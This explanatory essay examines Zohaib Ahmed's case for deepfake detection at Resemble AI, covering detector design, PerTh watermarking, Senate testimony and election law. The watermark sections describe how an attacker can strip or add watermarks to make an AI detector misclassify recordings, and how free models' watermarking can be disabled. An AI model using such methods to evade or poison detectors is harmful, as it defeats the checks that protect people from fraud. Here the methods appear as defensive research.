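# Zohaib Ahmed's case for deepfake detection and Resemble Detect

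## Who is Zohaib Ahmed, and what does Resemble Detect do?

Zohaib Ahmed is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Resemble AI, which began by supplying synthetic voices and now specialises in detecting them. Its main product, Resemble Detect, estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered an audio, video or image file. Ahmed has argued for wide use of such software since at least 2024, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *The growing problem of knowing what's real* (2026), an opinion article from late November, he writes that employees approve payments, reset accounts and screen job candidates based on voices and faces that anyone can now fake cheaply. He thinks employers can't realistically expect those employees to spot the fakes, and wants them to provide a simple way to check.

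A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a genuine recording. Voice cloning is generating speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of that voice. A generator is an AI model that produces synthetic media. A detector is a different model that judges from the media itself whether it is real or AI-generated, without help from whoever made the file. Watermarking relies on the maker to put a hidden, machine-readable signal, called a watermark, in the file to show where it came from, usually when the file is generated.

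The detection rate is the share of fakes that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags as fake. Neither rate means much alone, since a useless detector could, for example, achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every file.

### From game voices to detection

Ahmed studied computer science at the University of Toronto. According to a speaker biography from the conference organiser AWE, he then led engineering teams at BlackBerry, the travel company Hipmunk, the AI company Deepen AI and the augmented-reality company Magic Leap. At Hipmunk he was lead engineer of an AI travel assistant. According to ITIF's short biography, *Zohaib Ahmed*, he became interested in deep learning while working on user data at Magic Leap, then moved on to speech synthesis.

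Zohaib Ahmed and Saqib Muhammad founded Resemble AI in 2019, according to the company's *Building AI that stops AI misuse*. Game studios were releasing work faster than voice actors could record for it, and the founders proposed to generate the voices instead. Their first product, Resemble Clone, needed three minutes of sample audio to copy a voice, according to *Resemble AI Raises $2M* (2020). That report came from The Forge, a business incubator at McMaster University that had hosted the company for most of 2019. The company's best-known voice work was a clone of Andy Warhol's voice for a Netflix documentary. Ahmed discussed the clone in the podcast episode *Zohaib Ahmed CEO of Resemble AI on Synthetic Voices* (2022).

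Ahmed now says the founders were thinking about detection from early on, and there is some support for this. Alongside Resemble Clone they released a free tool, Resemblyzer, which The Forge described as a way to predict whether a voice was real or generated. But in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (2026), Ahmed describes it more narrowly, as a model for speaker verification and matching. Confirming that a voice belongs to a known person is a different task from detecting whether a machine produced it.

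Four years later, in July 2023, Resemble AI launched Resemble Detect, a commercial detector for audio only, together with an $8 million funding round. The launch announcement, carried by CMSWire as *Resemble AI Launches Deepfake Detector and Announces $8M Series A Round*, described a neural network that scores each recording from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be fake. The company added a web dashboard in December 2023, described in *Resemble AI Releases New Real-Time Deepfake Audio Detector* (2023). Ahmed listed a free public detector and a tool for checking voices during Google Meet calls in his *Written Testimony* (2024) for his Senate appearance in April 2024.

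Resemble AI followed with a second audio model, DETECT-2B, in 2024. That October it extended the product to still images and video, according to its announcement, *Introducing State-of-the-Art in Multimodal Deepfake Detection* (2024). DETECT-3B Omni arrived in December 2025 alongside a $13 million funding round that brought the company's total to $25 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025), which gives the founding year as 2018. The "3B" stands for three billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The company calls it one unified model, but according to its page on *DETECT-3B Omni*, the three billion are a combined total, and the system sends each file to a separate sub-model for audio, images or video.

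In 2026 the company made the detector more accessible to ordinary users by releasing a free Chrome extension and an automated X account that checks suspicious posts (Mitchell, *Resemble AI launches deepfake detector & threat report*, 2026). The current model, DETECT-World, came out in August. By late November there was also a plugin for Microsoft 365 Copilot that lets office workers ask in plain language whether a voice note is authentic.

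### How a detector of this kind works

Resemble AI's fullest public explanation is of DETECT-2B, its 2024 audio model. The company's engineers first gathered a large collection of speech clips in many languages, each labelled as real or synthetic. During training, the model predicts a clip's label, and a procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve the next prediction. Resemble AI used different speakers for training and testing so that the model could not score well by memorising particular voices.

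The model starts with wav2vec 2.0, an existing network that had already learned to represent speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Resemble AI's engineers froze that network and inserted small modules, called adapters, into its main layers. Training changes only the adapters, which steer the network towards differences between human and synthetic speech. Some of the sub-models add a component called Mamba, which processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from one moment to the next. This matters because signs of synthesis may lie in timing or pitch over a stretch of speech rather than at any single instant.

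When a customer submits a clip, the system converts it to a standard format and gives each short slice a "fakeness" score. It then combines these into one score for the clip and compares that with a threshold. A clip that scores 0.62 is labeled fake if the threshold is 0.5 and real if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold can raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and can't reduce either. Customers can adjust the threshold. A bank that follows up each alert with a phone call might accept many false alarms, while a newsroom about to declare a politician's recording fake would want very few.

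Little of this design is unique to Resemble AI. *Fake-Mamba* (2025), an academic paper on detecting synthetic speech, describes an earlier research system that also combined wav2vec 2.0 with Mamba. Resemble AI's June 2026 audio model still combines the two, according to the company's *Audio DFD model update* (2026). If its audio detector is better than others, the advantage probably comes more from the training data and tuning than from the basic architecture.

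The traces are mostly too faint for a person to hear, and engineers don't list them for the model. It learns whatever separates the real training examples from the fake ones. Ahmed told SiliconANGLE that it works only from the raw signal, without transcribing the speech or considering its context. He and three co-authors tested a version of that claim in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026). They had eight speakers record each of 640 sentences, half of them routine business talk and half typical of fraud, and used eight voice-cloning models to make an equal number of fakes, for 10,240 clips in all. If the detector responded to the words, its accuracy should have differed between the two kinds of sentence, but the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

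Accuracy also varied little with the speaker's sex, age or region of the United States. Every difference stayed within the two-point margin that Müller and colleagues had chosen, at 99% confidence. "Agnostic" is still slightly too strong a word, because the detector did a little better on women than on men and on easterners than on westerners, and chance would not readily explain these differences. Three of the four authors work for Resemble AI, and the fourth works for Deutsche Telekom, which Resemble AI lists as a customer.

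The finding applies to the detector, not to everything sold with it. Each result also passes through Resemble Intelligence, a layer that uses Google's Gemini model to explain the result in ordinary language. According to the current product page, *Know what's real with multimodal deepfake detection*, this layer does profile the speaker's language, dialect and emotion, and it classifies the type of fraud. Ahmed stresses that Gemini does not do the detecting. It bases its explanation on the output of the company's own models.

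### The "inverse generative model"

Ahmed calls his company's approach an "inverse generative model". According to SiliconANGLE, generative systems predict the next token, or small unit of output, in a sequence, and Resemble AI trains its detector to identify the mathematical traces of those predictions. The detector reverses the generative process by starting with a recording and estimating whether such a model produced it.

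"Inverse generative model" seems best read as a name for the detector's aim, which is to learn the marks that generators leave, whatever their design. Taken literally, the phrase overstates what the detector does, because it returns a score and does not run a generator backwards to recover the script or the voice sample. Generators also don't all work by predicting the next token. Of the eight cloning systems that Müller and colleagues used, E2 TTS generates speech without going token by token, F5-TTS uses a technique called flow matching, and MegaTTS 3 uses diffusion, which gradually refines random noise into a finished output.

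The phrase also implies that experience building generators makes a company better at catching their output. Ahmed's most concrete reason is training data. A detector needs a great deal of synthetic media to learn from, and he says this is not readily available and "you have to compute and create it". Resemble AI therefore runs newly published generator designs and trains its detector on the results. Ahmed also says his team sees changes in architecture coming and can extend the detector to a new technique in under an hour by adding or adjusting a small component instead of retraining the whole model.

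This is plausible, particularly for audio. But a competitor can get synthetic speech without building a generator, by downloading free voice models, including Resemble AI's own, and training on their output. Ahmed also cites the more than 17 million downloads of the company's open models as proof. Those downloads show that people want the models, but they are very little evidence of how well the company detects deepfakes. A comparison of detectors that differed only in their makers' experience with generators would be better evidence, and he does not offer one. The argument is weaker still for images and video, since Ahmed writes that the company's expertise "ran deepest" in audio.

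### What DETECT-World adds

A detector that has learned the traces of known generators may miss the output of a new one. The company's DETECT-World model is meant to address this problem. In *Introducing DETECT-World* (2026), five of the company's engineers and researchers say that the model still looks for generator traces but also evaluates whether a scene is physically coherent. Their examples of errors include light on a face that does not match the visible light sources, shadows that fall the wrong way, and a background that moves inconsistently with the foreground. Such errors could reveal a new generator's output even if its traces are unfamiliar.

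For video, Resemble AI started with V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of real footage. That training teaches a model to represent whatever is predictable from the surrounding space and time, such as an object keeping its shape as it turns. Resemble AI then retrained the whole model on hundreds of sources of manipulated images and video, including face swaps, altered lip movements, fully synthetic clips and partial edits. This training concentrates on the sources the model is currently getting wrong. The company adds compression and similar distortions to both real and fake examples so that the model can't use the distortions to identify fakes.

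The model processes a video in four-second windows and scores small patches of the picture. From those scores it produces an overall probability of manipulation, a timeline of suspicious frames and, for videos no longer than 60 seconds, a heatmap of suspicious areas. TB and colleagues caution that the score is a probability, not proof, and recommend human review of uncertain results when the stakes are high.

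The published design doesn't establish whether the model judges by physics. TB and colleagues cite research in which V-JEPA's prediction errors jumped when it processed physically impossible video. A detector could in principle measure those errors directly, but the one they describe learns from labelled fakes to score patches. This training rewards any feature that separates fake from real, so a generator's characteristic texture would serve as well as an impossible shadow. The starting model makes it reasonable to hope that physical cues play a part, but it doesn't show how large a part.

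The physical checks also don't obviously apply to a voice recording, which has no shadows or background. The launch post reports better results for audio but doesn't describe any new audio design. "World model" may therefore describe the product line more than the component that detects fake voices in phone fraud.

### The change of business in August 2026

In July 2026, Resemble AI's overview of its business still presented voice generation alongside detection and watermarking. On August 13, the day after DETECT-World launched, Ahmed announced that the company would no longer sell voice generation to new customers. It continues to support existing customers but will not build new voice models for commercial sale. He listed five products in their place: the detector, a watermarking tool, a service that matches a voice or face to an enrolled person, a service that recognises known patterns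 of fraud, and the explanation layer. He wrote that a growing number of deepfake attacks had made detection "the thing the world most needed from us", and that most of the files used in those attacks were images and video.

Ahmed therefore sells the deepfake detection he urges employers and governments to adopt. His company competes in that market and now depends on it for new customers. He is also unusually well informed, having spent seven years running a company that made the kind of synthetic speech he warns about.

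The company still offers voice cloning through its Chatterbox models, which are free to download and build on. One version can copy a voice in 23 languages from a single reference clip. In 2024 Ahmed told the Senate that customers of the company's cloning service had to record a statement of consent in the voice they wanted to copy. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does not have to use that service. Two of the eight generators that Müller and colleagues used to produce fakes for their test were versions of Chatterbox.

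## Why does Ahmed say watermarking needs detection beside it?

Resemble AI's free Chatterbox models add an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every clip they generate, unless the user turns it off. Ahmed recommends such watermarks, and his company sells them. But he argues that a business also needs a detector, mainly because watermarks alone give it no protection against fakes from someone else's system.

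### How PerTh hides a mark and reads it back

The name PerTh combines "perceptual" and "threshold". PerTh relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound stops a listener from hearing quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. According to Resemble AI's *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023), a neural network writes data as faint sound into the small regions that each loud part of a voice masks. It can write more data at frequencies where human hearing is less sensitive.

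The network keeps the data within the frequencies most common in speech, so anyone who tries to filter out the mark is likely to damage the voice as well. It also spreads the data through the clip, so any stretch that isn't silent is enough to recover it. A second model, the decoder, reads the data back. During training, the engineers add noise to the marked audio, stretch it, or shift it in time before the decoder receives it, so the system learns to produce marks that survive such changes.

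On its *PerTh Watermarker* page, Resemble AI says the decoder recovers nearly 100% of the data after common edits, including pitch shifts and filters. But in *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* (2026), Obaid Ahmed, the company's head of product, writes that the original version had four known weak spots, and that everyday edits such as pitch shifting and filtering could weaken the mark. The company says that PerTh Multimodal, released in June 2026, fixes these weaknesses. The new version also marks images, video and text.

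Resemble AI acknowledges that any watermark can be removed. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) reviews more discouraging research. One survey tested 22 watermarking schemes under 109 kinds of attack, and none survived every distortion. In another study, a voice-conversion model erased five systems' watermarks from speech, even when it recreated the same speaker's voice.

### What a mark proves, and why its absence proves nothing

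According to Resemble AI, watermarking is for checking whether a clip came from the company, and detection is for checking whether it is synthetic at all. If the decoder recovers the company's data from a clip, the clip very likely passed through a system that adds this mark. That doesn't show that the words are true or that the person whose voice was cloned agreed to it.

Even as evidence of origin, a watermark is weaker when anyone can download the software that adds it, as they can with the original PerTh. Müller and Debus used it to mark genuine human recordings.

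If the decoder finds no watermark, the recording may be genuine, but it may also come from a generator that adds no mark or one whose mark this decoder can't read, or someone may have removed the mark. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, points out that each developer's decoder recognises only that developer's marks. Users of free models can often disable marking by deleting a few lines of code. Müller and Debus turned off the built-in marking in the free generators they used, including Chatterbox.

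Content Credentials have a similar limitation. These are signed metadata that record a file's source and edits, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They are attached to the file, whereas a watermark is part of the sound or picture. If anyone alters the record, its digital signature no longer matches. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, explain that a valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. A screenshot removes the credential, and some social media sites strip it from uploads. Resemble AI sells watermarks and Content Credentials together because the watermark may survive when the metadata does not.

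### Outbound and inbound

Ahmed makes his current argument in *AI Watermarking in 2026* (August 4, 2026). He calls watermarking "outbound provenance" because it lets a company prove where its own media came from. Detection is "inbound screening", which checks media that arrives from outside. He thinks many companies buy watermarking as though it solved the whole deepfake problem, when it covers only what their own systems make.

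Ahmed's main example is a bank that uses an AI voice for customer service. Suppose a customer has a recording in which the bank's AI agent appears to promise a refund. If the decoder finds the bank's watermark, at least part of the recording probably came from the bank's system, and the bank can check its logs to see what the agent said. If the decoder finds no watermark, the recording could be a fake from elsewhere or a real recording of the agent whose watermark did not survive the phone line. Ahmed therefore tells companies to keep logs as well, and to test their watermarks against phone compression and replay through a loudspeaker.

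Suppose someone calls the bank's finance team in the chief executive's voice and asks for an urgent payment. A fraudster could have cloned the voice with any of dozens of tools, and has no reason to watermark it. The bank's decoder would find no watermark, but it would also find none if the real chief executive called, because people don't watermark their own voices. Watermarking can't distinguish the two calls, but a detector can at least estimate whether the voice is more likely to be real or cloned.

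This argument shows that watermarking leaves a gap, but not that a detector is the best way to fill it. The bank could also require staff to call the executive back on a known number, which would work even against a perfect clone.

The division between outbound and inbound is also a little too simple, because incoming media may carry watermarks. For example, a careless fraudster might use Chatterbox with its default settings, which could leave a PerTh mark in the call. Resemble AI's watermarking product can read C2PA credentials and Google's SynthID watermark as well as its own marks. A bank should therefore check incoming media for marks too, as long as it doesn't treat the absence of one as reassuring.

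### How Ahmed's emphasis changed

Resemble AI has offered both watermarking and detection since 2023, but it has not always distinguished their roles so clearly. When it introduced its PerTh watermark, it described detection as unfinished work in a "cat-and-mouse game" with generators and presented PerTh as an extra layer of security that practitioners could add in the meantime.

The company then proposed watermarking and detection as a single framework to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In an undated submission, *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, Resemble AI describes using the watermark to trace speech to its source and Resemble Detect to look for cloned voices. For example, phone companies could use the detector to scan calls for fraud, which Ahmed now calls inbound screening. But the company also promises "comprehensive protection"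 if voice-cloning providers adopt the framework. It concedes that getting them all to do so would be difficult, and doesn't discuss what happens if some refuse.

Ahmed also offered both tools in his April 2024 Senate testimony. But for that year's elections, he called watermarking a "readily available solution" for verifying audio, and wanted campaigns to mark even candidates' genuine statements. He said this would help voters tell authorised voices from unauthorised deepfakes. A mark could help confirm a recording that a campaign had marked, but an unmarked recording would not necessarily be fake, since a bystander's phone recording of a real speech would have no mark.

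Two other witnesses challenged the reliance on marks, including Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), he said that watermarking assumes "all the bad actors will follow the same rules", but many free tools and apps will not. His company therefore examines only the media and reports a probability, which a customer can combine with other evidence.

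Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the detection company Deep Media, wanted several layers of defense. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (2024), he called metadata and watermarks important first steps that bad actors could easily get around. At the hearing, he proposed adding detection, a database of file fingerprints, and "AI poisoning", which alters a photo so that an AI tool trying to manipulate it produces garbage. He said detection was not enough by itself either. In later written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2024), Deep Media added that genuine media may also lack metadata, so missing metadata doesn't prove that a file is fake.

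Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, raised the limits of watermarking with Ahmed. Ahmed answered that his company's marks were inaudible and very hard to remove. He also wanted the makers of generators held accountable. He thus addressed the worry that someone might strip a mark, but not Colman's point that many fakes will never have one. Colman repeated that point soon afterwards and added that a wrong mark could create "a false sense of security".

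By August 2026 Ahmed was making much the same argument as Colman. He wrote that marking a company's own output does not stop an attacker from making a fake on another system and sending it in. The new emphasis suited his company, which was about to stop selling voice generation to new customers, and Colman and Gupta also had detectors to sell. But the argument holds whether or not we trust them, because someone has to add a watermark and a fraudster can choose not to.

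### The case for marking

The best argument for watermarks is that a watermark, when present, can be much firmer evidence than a detector's score. A score of 90% is an estimate based on the detector's training examples, and it may be badly wrong for a new kind of recording. A watermark backed by a signed record can identify the system that made the file. The bank would much rather have that record than a score in a dispute over what its own agent said.

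Young and colleagues describe how to get the strongest version of this evidence. The generator attaches a signed C2PA record, stores a copy of it elsewhere, and hides an identifier for that copy in a watermark. If a website strips the metadata, a checker can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. Young and colleagues call the result "high-confidence" validation.

A watermark alone doesn't meet that standard. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet* reports that the Microsoft team modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 achieved high confidence. All 20 required either a valid C2PA record or a watermark that led to one. Watermark detection is also probabilistic, as Young and colleagues note, and someone who knows how a scheme works may be able to forge its marks.

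In January 2024, Srinivasan also argued for marking because detectors would probably become less reliable as generators improved. Srinivasan thought it was realistic to aim for popular commercial models to mark most AI-generated media, but accepted that determined attackers would avoid marking. That would help with ordinary AI content online but do little for the bank's finance team, which has to deal with determined attackers.

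### When watermarks mislead the detector

Watermarking and detection seem to complement each other, since each covers something the other misses. Nicolas Müller and Pascal Debus found that one can also damage the other. Both work at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, and Müller also works at Resemble AI.

If all the fakes in a detector's training data carry a watermark and none of the real recordings do, the watermark is the easiest difference for it to learn. The detector then performs very well on similar data but learns little about how synthetic speech differs from human speech.

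To test this, the researchers trained two copies of AASIST, an academic detector, on ASVspoof19, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. The only difference was that one copy learned from the original clips and the other from the same clips with PerTh added to every fake. They then tested both copies on 71,237 other clips, adding watermarks to the fakes, the genuine recordings, both or neither.

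They measured the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags genuine recordings. A lower EER is better, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Test clips that carried a mark | EER, trained without marks | EER, trained with marked fakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine recordings only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
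| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained on marked fakes looks excellent in the first row, where the test has the same pattern as its training. Its error rate rises to 31.2% when the marks are removed and to 74.6%, far worse than guessing, when only the genuine recordings are marked. The other detector has an error rate of 16.4% on those same clips. Marks alone have little effect on a detector that has not learned to rely on them, so the first detector's high error rates come from its training.

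An attacker can therefore strip the mark from a fake to make it pass as real, or add a mark to a real recording to make it look fake. At its ordinary threshold, the detector flagged 58% of genuine recordings after PerTh was added to them, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Two further detector designs showed the same pattern. The detector trained on marked fakes also did about nine percentage points worse on two other collections of speech, neither of which contained watermarks.

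This experiment was a deliberate worst case, because every fake in training had a watermark and no genuine recording did. Real training data is more mixed, so the researchers also tested a commercial detector, from a vendor their paper does not name, through its public interface. They gave it 100 genuine English recordings, with and without each watermark. PerTh raised the false-positive rate from about 4% to 13%.

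That is a difference of only nine recordings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech from Chatterbox and other generators that add PerTh by default, which could explain the effect. WavMark, a watermark the researchers had no reason to think was in the training data, did not raise the rate.

The commercial detector still caught nearly all the fakes after their watermark was removed, so it had evidently learned real signs of synthesis as well as the mark. But someone could discredit a genuine speaker's recording by adding a watermark to it. Ahmed's 2024 proposal to watermark candidates' real statements could have caused the same problem by accident if voters had checked those statements with a detector like this one.

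Müller and Debus remedied the problem simply, by retraining AASIST on the original clips plus a second copy of every clip, real and fake, with PerTh added. The mark no longer helped to separate real clips from fake ones, so the detector stopped relying on it. Its EER on unmarked clips fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without marks. Adding PerTh to genuine recordings now changed the detector's false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. They showed this for one watermark and one detector design, and did not retest the commercial product.

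A detector trained this way ignores watermarks, so a company that wants the evidence they carry needs a separate decoder to find them. This supports Ahmed's view that the tools have separate jobs. It also means the tools don't complement each other automatically, because whoever trains the detector has to account for the watermarks in circulation, and probably again when a new one becomes common.

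Obaid Ahmed goes further, saying that a company can catch this problem only if it builds both the watermark and the detector. He says Resemble AI trains its own detector on marked real and marked fake audio. Building both probably does make the problem easier to notice, but it isn't necessary, because PerTh is free to download and Müller and Debus have published about 7,000 clips that any vendor can use to test for the shortcut. Obaid Ahmed doesn't say how often Resemble Detect flags genuine speech before and after someone adds a watermark, which is the useful figure for a buyer.

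## What has Ahmed asked of election officials, platforms and the media?

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received a recorded call that sounded like President Biden. It said, "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The call-monitoring company Nomorobo estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to the *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 628* reports that investigators found that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired Paul Carpenter to make the recording.

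The robocall was the main example at the Senate subcommittee hearing where Ahmed testified on April 16, 2024. He played four clips of a colleague's voice and asked the senators to guess which one was real. The second was real, and software had generated the other three. He then described his company's detector, which he said was 98% accurate, and made recommendations involving platforms, election officials, Congress and the press.

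### What he proposed

Ahmed wanted widely used platforms to build in deepfake detection, as phone services build in spam filters. He wrote that this would protect people "regardless of their own resources or knowledge", since a filter works even when its user suspects nothing. He also pointed to YouTube, which he said uses a watermark in the broadcast to block uploads of NFL footage. That comparison only partly works, because a new deepfake may carry no such mark. The method would be more useful after someone had identified a fake, when a platform could block further copies.

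Ahmed proposed giving voters and election officials a public register of all AI-generated election content, where anyone could look up an item's origin. Honest campaigns might use the register, but whoever was behind the robocall would not have listed the call there, so someone else would have had to identify it as fake and add it. He also wanted an app or website where people could upload a suspicious recording and get an instant answer.

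When Blumenthal asked him to say more about this database, Ahmed instead described a public catalogue of past incidents that students and employees could use to learn how attacks work. This would be easier to build because it doesn't need the cooperation of the people making the fakes, but it wouldn't tell people whether a new recording was real.

He wanted Congress to require labels on AI-generated election content, like the disclaimers at the end of political advertisements. He also wanted strict penalties for malicious use, including fines and the loss of broadcasting licences for outlets that knowingly spread AI-generated misinformation. In a recap three days later, *Resemble AI at US Senate* (2024), he wrote of "overwhelming support" for accountability measures that could include revoking licences. Witnesses and senators favoured penalties, but nobody mentioned broadcasting licences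 aloud at the hearing.

He also proposed a national task force of companies, agencies, academics and civil society groups to develop standards and coordinate efforts to detect fakes. A public certification programme would set standards for watermarks, which independent experts would regularly try to defeat. He did not propose certifying detectors, which is a serious omission. If platforms screened everyone's uploads, a detector that wrongly flagged a candidate's genuine recording could do as much damage as one that missed a fake.

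Ahmed offered journalists help more than he asked anything of them. Resemble AI had made its detector free to anyone with an audio file or a YouTube link. It also published weekly reports on deepfake incidents, which it hoped would help reporters identify fakes sooner.

Labels and penalties are the only measures that Ahmed clearly wanted the law to impose. He was ambiguous about platforms. In his written testimony he wrote of collaboration, but at the hearing he spoke of "allowing platforms—or enforcing platforms" to use watermarking or detection. Senator Amy Klobuchar later asked him in writing whether he agreed that voters could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. In his answer, Ahmed supported mandatory labels, the register and voter education, but did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough.

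### Skipping the line

Ahmed told the senators that his company had tried for a while to get its detector onto the platforms. With the elections only months away, the company "kind of skipped the line" and offered a tool directly to consumers. He compared the situation to the web of 1998, when people built their own sites on the hosting service GeoCities and malware spread freely. He said people could not expect their browser to show a red warning screen until the mid-2010s.

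This is a better argument for detection on platforms than for the free tool. A browser shows the red screen whether or not the user suspects anything, whereas the free detector helped only people who already doubted a recording, had a copy or link, and knew the tool existed.

Ben Colman of Reality Defender wanted Congress to require platforms to find and remove dangerous deepfakes, with penalties for those that failed. Colman (2024) justified this in his written testimony by saying that election deepfakes in Taiwan and Slovenia had reached millions of people in minutes, while exposing them took hours or days. He said that platforms already check uploads for violence, child abuse imagery and copyrighted songs, and that a scan for AI-generated media would be one more check. At a minimum, he wanted platforms to warn users that something may be fake. Colman was open about his commercial interest,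 saying that regulations should require the platforms "to use us".

Senator Josh Hawley doubted that such checks worked, since platforms were full of real child abuse imagery despite them. He preferred to let victims sue. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media pointed out that platforms can't scan end-to-end encrypted messages. He also said that misinformation spread by phone is a very different problem from misinformation on social media.

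Gupta's last point matters here because nobody had to upload the robocall to a platform, so Colman's proposed duty would not have stopped it. Ahmed's spam filter is better suited to this case, and his competitor Pindrop, a voice-security company, has since helped build something similar. In *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall*, Pindrop says it worked for seven months with YouMail, which monitors calls across the major US carriers, and that YouMail has added Pindrop's detector to its robocall defences.

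### What would a detector have added in New Hampshire?

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, told the senators how officials had countered the call. Reporters began phoning him about it that Sunday. The woman whose number appeared on the caller ID received about a dozen calls from strangers, learned about the message from one of them and alerted the attorney general, according to Poynter (2024). On Monday, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), told voters to disregard the message. State and national reporters, already there for the primary, spread the warning widely.

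Scanlan said turnout then broke records in both parties' primaries. Blumenthal replied that nobody could know what turnout would have been without the calls, and Scanlan agreed.

A good detector could have made officials more confident on Monday, when they said only that the message appeared artificial "based on initial indications". But they didn't need to establish that to warn people. The message urged voters to "save" their vote for November, which implied that voting in the primary would use it up, and that was false whoever was speaking. Scanlan also noted that a human impressionist could have made the same call. It would have been just as deceptive, but even a perfect detector would have found no synthetic speech in it.

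Audio analysis did help to identify the software. Pindrop's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), reported in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* on January 25, two days after the vote, that the voice had probably come from ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs suspended the account of the recording's creator, according to a source quoted by Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake*. But investigators found the company that sent the calls, Life Corporation of Texas, by tracing the calls through the phone network. When the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced this on February 6, it still could not confirm that ElevenLabs' software was involved.

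The robocall is therefore a weak example of the need for detectors, but it was also unusually easy to counter. Blumenthal warned that a deepfake in a city council race might attract no attention, especially where the local newspaper had closed. Ahmed gave a harder example, a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, berating his staff. Officials could refute the robocall's message without knowing who had spoken, but the Starmer recording mattered only if the voice was his, so a reliable detector would help much more in a case like that.

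### What lawmakers have adopted

Congress passed neither of the main election deepfake bills Klobuchar was promoting in 2024. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates and let the candidates sue. The other would have required disclaimers on political advertisements substantially generated by AI, which is close to the labelling Ahmed supported. On July 31, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Fischer of Nebraska objected to each, according to the Congressional Record (2024). She said the ban was too broad and its vague terms would chill protected speech, and that the disclaimer bill would also burden free speech.

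Senators reintroduced the ban in March 2025, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no progress beyond referral to committee. The states moved faster, and Klobuchar counted 18 with laws on AI in elections by July 2024, eight of which required disclaimers.

California has gone further with a law that covers AI-generated media in general. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible or audible one, and supply a free AI detection tool.

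That requirement resembles Ahmed's upload-and-check website but is much narrower. Under the *California AI Transparency Act*, a provider's tool only has to tell users whether that provider's own system made or altered a file. Someone with a suspicious recording might have to try one company's tool after another, and a fake from a generator whose provider doesn't cooperate could go undetected by all of them. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must also scan what people post, as Colman wanted, but only for provenance data, so the duty doesn't cover unmarked fakes.

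The European Union has made a similar choice. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generative systems to label their output with machine-readable marks, and anyone who makes a deepfake with such a system to disclose it. Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

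The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, commits its signatories to provide tools that detect their marks. It leaves "forensic detection", which looks for AI-generated content without relying on a mark, optional. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that this is because the Code treats forensic detection as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. That is awkward for Ahmed, though a bank might still reasonably use a tool that isn't good enough for a legal mandate.

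Lawmakers have mostly adopted the labels and marks that Ahmed supported in 2024. None of these measures requires the kind of detector that he now considers essential alongside them.

### From voters to employees

By November 2026, Ahmed was mainly addressing employers. His opinion article that month mentions manipulated public opinion and fabricated news footage, but it is mostly about fraud at work, and he asks nothing of legislators in it. Employers are a better audience for his business because they can buy a detector without waiting for a law or a platform's cooperation.

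Ahmed cites some outside evidence that the problem is common. In a September 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of 297 senior cybersecurity leaders reported a deepfake attack on an employee's audio call in the previous twelve months, and 36% reported one on a video call. These figures don't show how many attacks succeeded.

Ahmed's figures for the total harm come from his own company's Deepfake Incident Database. He writes that it has tracked more than 1,500 verified incidents in 2026, with $1.5 billion in direct losses. The article does not explain what makes an incident "verified", how the company estimates losses, or whether it could count one campaign several times. The average loss is about $1 million per incident, but a few very large frauds could account for most of the total. He also gives an "estimated reach of 407.5 billion", without a unit. That is about fifty times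 the world's population, so it can't be a count of different people. The database may be useful as a collection of cases, but its totals are not a reliable measure of the amount of deepfake fraud.

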